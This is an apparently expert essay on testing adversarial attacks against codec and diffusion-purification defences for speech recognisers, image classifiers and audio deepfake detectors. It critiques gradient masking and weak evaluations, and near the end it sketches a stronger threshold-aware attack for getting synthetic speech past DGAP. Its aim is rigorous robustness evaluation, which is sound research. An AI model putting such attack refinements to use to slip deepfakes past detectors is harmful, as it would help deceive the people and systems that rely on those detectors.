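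An attack can also be compared with one that uses a meaningless gradient. Räber and colleagues did this with Hyperprior, a learned image codec that they placed in front of an image classifier. With each pixel change limited to 4/255 of the brightness range, 400 steps of PGD through the codec lowered accuracy from 79.20% to 78.92%. When they replaced the gradient through the codec with a random vector, accuracy was 79.22%, so the original gradient had given the attacker essentially no help.

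A likely cause is rounding, which also affects audio codecs. Hyperprior rounds its internal values, and if its software returns the true derivative of rounding, the gradient is zero. Treating the codec as the identity on the backward pass cut accuracy to 10.94%, so the codec was not robust.

For an audio codec, the equivalent control would replace the signs of the surrogate gradient with random ones and leave the rest of the attack unchanged, including the number of steps, step size and projection. This makes it a fairer comparison than adding uniform noise once. If the real attack does no better than this control, the surrogate gradient isn't helping it.

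### A budget at which the attack has to succeed

If the budget ε is at least the recording's peak amplitude, an attacker can set δ = −x and turn the recording into silence. A recogniser that then outputs nothing has a WER of 100%, because every word counts as a deletion. One that invents words in the silence may have an even higher WER.

The experimenter can check the attack against a known result by measuring the word error rate (WER) when silence is passed through the codec and recogniser. If a recording peaks at 0.3, an attack with ε = 0.3 can cancel it completely, so the attack should reach at least the WER that silence gives. If silence gives a WER near 100% but the attack levels off at 30%, something is wrong with the attack, even if its results at small budgets look plausible.

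Prescott and colleagues tested no perturbations larger than ε = 0.02. At that size, WER under BPDA+EOT was still below 25% with every neural codec. Extending the curve to 0.05, 0.1 and beyond would show whether the attack ever brings recognition close to total failure. Perturbations that large are not subtle, but they would be used only to test the attack.

Any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.005 is also allowed at 0.01, so the highest possible WER can't fall as ε rises. If the measured WER does fall, the experimenter can reuse the perturbation found at the smaller ε and treat the drop as a sign that the attack was poorly optimised.

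### More steps, fresh starts and simpler attacks

If doubling the number of steps raises WER substantially, the original attack stopped too early, and the experimenter should keep adding steps until WER levels off. With SoftVQ-PGD, the experimenter should also stretch the temperature schedule. If τ still reaches 0.1 at step 100, the extra steps all use a nearly hard quantiser rather than the higher temperatures at which the gradients are smoother.

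A flat curve can still mislead, because a weak attack can also stop improving with more steps. Prescott and colleagues ran BPDA+EOT for up to 500 steps and gained almost nothing, but it was still a weak attack.

PGD starts from a random perturbation, and a quantiser's cells could trap the search near that point. Restarting from new random perturbations gives the attack more chances to succeed. If one run has a 20% chance of finding a harmful perturbation for a given recording, and the runs are independent, five runs have a 67% chance of finding at least one. The step size also matters, because very small steps may never leave a cell and very large ones may skip over harmful perturbations.

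Attacks that use less information, such as ones that ignore the codec, are also worth trying. If one of them does more damage than the adaptive attack, as PGD did compared with BPDA+EOT, the adaptive result overstates the defence's robustness.

Gradient-free attacks provide another check of this kind, because they need only the loss from the real system. Their failure is weak evidence of robustness, since accurately estimating a gradient over 160,000 audio samples takes a huge number of queries. Restricting the search to combinations of, say, 400 fixed sounds greatly reduces that number. Under the same assumptions as before, eight pairs of noise samples give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about √(8/400), or 0.14, to the true gradient within that smaller space, compared with 0.007 for the full recording. Such a search will miss many perturbations, so it is especially worrying if it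 beats the white-box attack.

An attacker sometimes gets more useful gradients from a simplified copy of a defence than from the defence itself. Räber and colleagues tested a defence that compresses an image with JPEG 50 times in a row. When PGD differentiated through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.92%, compared with 69.92% without an attack. When it differentiated through only one round, accuracy on the full 50-round defence fell to 7.10%. The other 49 rounds had made the gradients less useful to the attacker but had not protected the classifier.

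A deep residual vector quantiser (RVQ) might also make a codec seem more robust than it is, since the attacker has to pass gradients through a long chain of softened stages. An experimenter could check this by optimising a perturbation through the first eight codebooks, then testing it on the same codec with all 32. If this perturbation is more effective than one optimised through all 32, some of the deeper codec's apparent robustness is due to the weakness of the direct attack.

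### Scoring each recording by its worst result

When a defence is tested with several attacks, the usual practice is to average each attack's WER over all the recordings and report the highest average. This understates what an attacker can do, because they can use a different attack on each recording.

| Recording | WER, attack A | WER, attack B | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
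| 2 | 60% | 15% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 30% | 28.3% | 43.3% |

Neither attack averages more than 30%, but an attacker who runs both and keeps the better perturbation for each recording gets 43.3%. In general, for n recordings and a set of attacks a,

(1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ WERᵢₐ ≥ maxₐ (1/n) Σᵢ WERᵢₐ

The two sides are equal only when one attack is at least as good as the others on every recording. Attack B causes most of the damage to the first recording, although it looks redundant if we compare only the averages.

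The candidates should include every restart, the perturbation from non-adaptive PGD, and the unmodified recording, so that a bad attack cannot make the system look better than it does on clean speech. All the attacks need to run on the same recordings. Prescott and colleagues used 1,000 recordings for PGD and 500 for the adaptive attacks. If the 500 are a subset of the 1,000, they could calculate the worst results from the transcripts they already have.

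WER has no upper limit, so a few transcripts with long runs of inserted words can sharply raise the average of worst results. It would help to also report the median and the share of recordings whose WER exceeds a fixed level, such as 50%.

Choosing the worst result is fair for a fixed codec, because the same audio always produces the same output. With a random defence, an experimenter who tries one perturbation many times may simply be selecting an unlucky draw. Räber and colleagues saw this when they attacked a diffusion purifier on 64 images that the classifier had originally classified correctly. Over steps 50 to 100, average accuracy was 28.1%, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every step. The lower figure estimates what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts. To measure how often a single submission succeeds, the experimenter should choose the perturbation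 first, then retest it with fresh randomness.

The attack also has to be scored on audio that somebody could submit. At ε = 0.0001, the budget is about 3.3 steps of 16-bit audio, and rounding to the nearest step can change a sample by up to 15% of the budget. An attack tested only in memory, at higher precision, might lose some of its effect when saved to a 16-bit file.

Finally, each result should include the codec's WER on clean speech. If one codec goes from 5% to 25% under attack and another goes from 38% to 42%, the attack adds far fewer errors to the second, but the first still gives better transcripts in both conditions. Operators need the absolute WER to judge whether the system is usable, because the increase measures only the harm the attack does.

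### What changed between two versions of a paper

The work by Prescott and colleagues illustrates how much these checks can matter. The first version, from March 2026, was titled *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. In its abstract, they stated that the gains from neural codecs persisted under adaptive attacks and that neural codecs outperformed traditional compression.

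The revised version added SoftVQ-PGD and withdrew that general claim. Its abstract warns that BPDA+EOT can overestimate robustness and that the advantage of intermediate depths is not stable under adaptive evaluation. It still concludes that neural codecs can help against specific kinds of attacker. (The original abstract remains in circulation, including on a publications page at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, so it is worth checking which version someone is citing.)

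The revision deals with the most serious problem, but leaves several checks undone:

| Check | What the two versions report |
|---|---|
| Loss through the defended system | BPDA+EOT moved it modestly, SoftVQ-PGD much more |
| Very large budgets | nothing above ε = 0.02 |
| More steps | up to 500 for BPDA+EOT, 100 for SoftVQ-PGD |
| Several restarts | no comparison |
| Tuned temperatures | one schedule for every codec and depth |
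| Transferred attack | PGD beat BPDA+EOT at ε = 0.01; SoftVQ-PGD generally beat both at 0.005 |
| Gradient-free attack | none |
| Clean speech through the codec | measured at every depth |
| Worst result for each recording | not reported |
| Targeted attacks | none |
| Recognisers | base-sized Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 |

Restarts and temperature tuning are the obvious next experiments because they only require rerunning the existing attack. Trying five starting points with each of four temperature schedules would take 2,000 codec passes per recording, 2.5 times as many as BPDA+EOT used. Keeping the worst of the 20 results for each recording would give a much more convincing estimate than a single run.

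The comparison with traditional codecs is also less settled than in the first version. SoftVQ-PGD relies on codebooks, so it cannot attack Opus or MP3 in the same way. BPDA+EOT also did less damage than PGD on Opus. A fair ranking would need an attack equally well adapted to Opus.

Results could shift in either direction with larger recognisers. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran targeted and untargeted attacks on speech recognisers with various architectures. The relative strength of the attacks varied considerably between architectures, and they warned against blindly trusting the results of some attacks. SoftVQ-PGD may therefore not be the strongest attack on every recogniser, even if it is the strongest of the three on the two models tested so far.

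### Image codecs under stronger attacks

Adaptive attacks do not always break a compression defence completely. Räber and colleagues argue that image codecs with realistic reconstructions have some real robustness, and they tested this with a wider range of attacks than anyone has used on audio codecs.

In the experiments, each codec sits in front of ResNet50, a standard classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. HiFiC's training rewards realistic images, while Hyperprior, JPEG and ELIC are designed to keep the output numerically close to the input. MRIC and CRDR each have a realism setting, β, that the user can change without changing the network. They are especially useful because comparing two settings of one codec avoids many of the differences between separate models.

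The attacks differed mainly in how they dealt with the codec:

- PGD either ignored the codec or used the gradients available from the codec's own software. For JPEG, the researchers wrote a smooth approximation.
- BPDA used either the identity or a U-Net on the backward pass. The U-Net is a separate neural network that the researchers trained to predict the codec's output from its input.
- An attack on the codec alone ignored the classifier and tried to make the reconstructed image as different as possible from the input.

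The results below are classification accuracies at a budget of 4/255, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Codec | No attack | Attack on codec alone | PGD ignoring codec | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net | PGD through codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.82% | 48.76% | 10.94% | 0.98% | 78.84% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 68.67% | 65.68% | 18.70% | 5.19% | 8.72% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 54.48% | 58.79% | 40.00% | 17.98% | 16.43% |
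| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.20% | 59.52% | 44.65% | 24.04% | 11.83% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 41.28% | 44.92% | 39.36% | 28.96% | 16.30% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 55.67% | 59.80% | 56.36% | 47.62% | 35.88% |

No attack is best for every codec. Testing with PGD alone would make Hyperprior look almost perfectly robust, and testing with identity BPDA alone would do the same for CRDR's high-realism setting. Räber and colleagues report the best attack for each codec, but not the worst result for each image across attacks, so even their lowest robustness figures may be too high.

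Identity BPDA did particularly badly on high-realism CRDR. It left accuracy at 56.36%, slightly above the 55.67% from the attack that did not involve the classifier. The gap was larger at 16/255, where the accuracies were 47.10% and 36.68% respectively. EnCodec, DAC and Mimi are also trained against a network that distinguishes their output from real audio, so their reconstructions may resemble HiFiC's more than JPEG's. That would fit the weak results of identity BPDA on neural audio codecs.

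An audio attacker could also target only the codec, looking for perturbations that make it garble speech. This would not require knowing which recogniser comes next. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025) warn in *NIC-RobustBench* that small perturbations can cause severe artefacts in the output of learned image codecs and break the models that use that output. To measure the damage to speech, the attacker would need something better than the squared difference between waveforms, which would reward a harmless shift in timing.

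### Learned stand-ins for the codec

With the U-Net, the attacker replaces the gradient through the codec with J_Uᵀ g, where J_U is the U-Net's Jacobian and g is the classifier's gradient. The U-Net has no quantiser, unlike the codec, and it can learn how the codec changes different parts of an image, which the identity cannot.

Räber and colleagues trained the U-Net for 20 epochs to minimise the absolute difference between its output and the codec's. They used each batch of images once unaltered and three times with added noise, so that the U-Net would learn how the codec responds to perturbed inputs. In the table above, it beat the identity on every codec and was the strongest attack on Hyperprior and JPEG.

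A stand-in can copy the codec's output accurately and still give the attacker inaccurate gradients, because gradients depend on how the output responds to small changes in the input. The U-Net stand-in also failed against a diffusion purifier. In a test on 100 images at 8/255, accuracy was 69% under the U-Net attack and 68% with no attack. Räber and colleagues think the U-Net could not capture how much the purifier's random output varies.

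An audio codec with a fixed RVQ depth has no random output, so a learned stand-in might work better. The stand-in would still have to predict waveform details that depend on thousands of codebook choices, and averaging over uncertain timing could blur the details an attacker needs. Nobody appears to have tried a learned stand-in on a codec defence for speech recognition. It would be a useful alternative to SoftVQ-PGD because its errors would probably differ.

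### Does realism really help?

The high-realism setting did better with both adjustable codecs. For MRIC, accuracy at 4/255 was 39.00% with high realism and 26.68% with low realism. At 16/255, it was 6.40% and 2.90%, respectively.

Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realism might help. A realistic reconstruction looks like the classifier's training images, so compression artefacts are less likely to cause errors. The codec also adds plausible details, such as the texture of leaves, which may mask what remains of the perturbation.

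But the MRIC figures come from attacks with only 10 steps, the default in most of their PGD experiments. They varied the number of steps for CRDR, using 5,000 images, and the difference was large:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 16/255 | High realism, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 3.84% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 0.70% | 4.06% |
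| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 0.38% | 2.54% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 0.28% | 1.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 0.26% | 1.30% |

Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 400 nearly halved the accuracy of high-realism CRDR at 4/255. Most of the drop came within the first 50 steps, and the last 200 made little difference, so the 400-step attack seems close to the limit of this method. If MRIC's accuracy fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 39.00% to about 21%. MRIC was also tested against fewer kinds of attack, with no identity BPDA, U-Net or codec-only attacks.

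The longer attack also narrows the gap between the two CRDR settings at 4/255, from 19.9 percentage points to 11.5, which is less than the 15.9-point gap with no attack. Part of high realism's advantage therefore comes from doing less damage to clean images. But realism also seems to help against the attack at this budget, since high-realism CRDR keeps 31% of its clean accuracy under the 400-step attack, compared with 17% for low-realism CRDR. At 16/255, both settings have essentially failed.

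Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the benefit of realism, because the attack breaks CRDR completely at large budgets, which shows that the gradients are usable. This rules out the total failure they saw with Hyperprior, but not a weaker form of masking. The 10-step attack also did great damage at 16/255, but at 4/255 it lowered high-realism CRDR's accuracy by only about 60% as many points as the 400-step attack did.

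The standard deviation of the loss around successful attacks, a measure of its roughness, was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. The codec made the loss surface about six times rougher, and higher realism did not make it rougher still. This supports the claim that realism adds no extra masking, but it does not show how much masking the two settings share.

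Another check used gradients from one realism setting to attack another. At 8/255, accuracy for high-realism CRDR was 24.32% when the attacker used gradients from the same setting and 21.18% with gradients from a more moderate one. The attack worked better with the mismatched gradients, so some masking is present, though the effect is only about three percentage points. Räber and colleagues acknowledge this masking in their discussion of repeated compression.

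At 16/255, the U-Net attack through high-realism CRDR reduced accuracy to 7.98%, while PGD reduced it to 13.93%. One proposed explanation is that gradient masking increases at this perturbation size. A simpler one is that the U-Net attack had 100 steps and PGD had 10. With 100 steps, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.54%.

Räber and colleagues put CRDR, a realistic codec, in front of 11 leading classifiers from a public robustness ranking, and accuracy fell for all of them, by 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255. An operator with a robust recogniser should therefore test whether a codec helps before putting one in front of it.

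The most direct test of the realism hypothesis for speech would be to train the same codec with and without the network that scores how real its output sounds. Running SoftVQ-PGD on both versions, at several step counts, would show whether the image result carries over. The three codecs in current experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that network.

### Identity gradients in a recent audio defence

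Researchers still use identity BPDA as their main adaptive test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) uses it to evaluate a defence for synthetic speech detectors. The attacker perturbs synthetic speech so that the detector accepts it as genuine.

The defence, DGAP, first purifies the audio lightly with a diffusion model and compares the detector's scores before and after. If the score for genuine speech drops by more than a threshold, DGAP purifies the original audio much more strongly and the detector scores that version instead. Otherwise, DGAP keeps the original audio.

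DGAP worked well against the ordinary ℓ∞ version of PGD. Under this attack, the detectors AASIST and RawGAT-ST had equal error rates (EERs) of 4.25% and 4.33%. In the adaptive test, at the same budget of ε = 0.005, these rose to 25.00% and 13.33%. The adaptive attack kept the change in score just below the threshold, so DGAP flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, compared with more than 90% under ordinary PGD.

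This attack found a real weakness, so the identity approximation had some use here, but the attack was probably not close to the worst case. In image experiments, treating a diffusion purifier as the identity had badly underestimated the attacker. This attack also used only 20 steps, with eight random samples per step, whereas the non-adaptive attack on RawGAT-ST had needed 100 steps. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or samples might produce a stronger attack.

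Computing time explains much of this. Light purification takes about 6 seconds per recording for AASIST, and strong purification takes another 42 seconds. Running the defence 160 times therefore takes at least 16 minutes per recording, and more than two hours if every run triggers strong purification. Processing several samples at once could reduce that, but a 400-step attack would still be slow. An attacker with one valuable recording might be willing to wait, even if a researcher with hundreds of recordings is not.

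Because of the computation required, the adaptive test used only 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings, so each recording accounts for 0.83 percentage points of the error rate in its class. Under attack, DGAP's equal error rate (EER) was lower than that of ordinary diffusion purification by 1.67 points on AASIST and 0.84 on RawGAT-ST, or about two recordings and one recording respectively. The experiment is too small to show that DGAP resists adaptive attacks better, though DGAP did less damage to clean recordings.

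A better attack could put the threshold into the objective. If s is the detector's score for genuine speech, P is the light purification and η is the threshold, the attacker would solve

maximise s(x + δ) subject to s(x + δ) − s(P(x + δ)) ≤ η

along with the usual limit on δ. This attacker never needs a gradient through the strong purification, because the aim is to avoid triggering it. They could also differentiate through a shortened version of the light purification instead of using the identity. Räber and colleagues managed to compute gradients through an entire diffusion purifier by attacking a version with only nine steps, although two high-end GPUs still needed two days to process 64 images.
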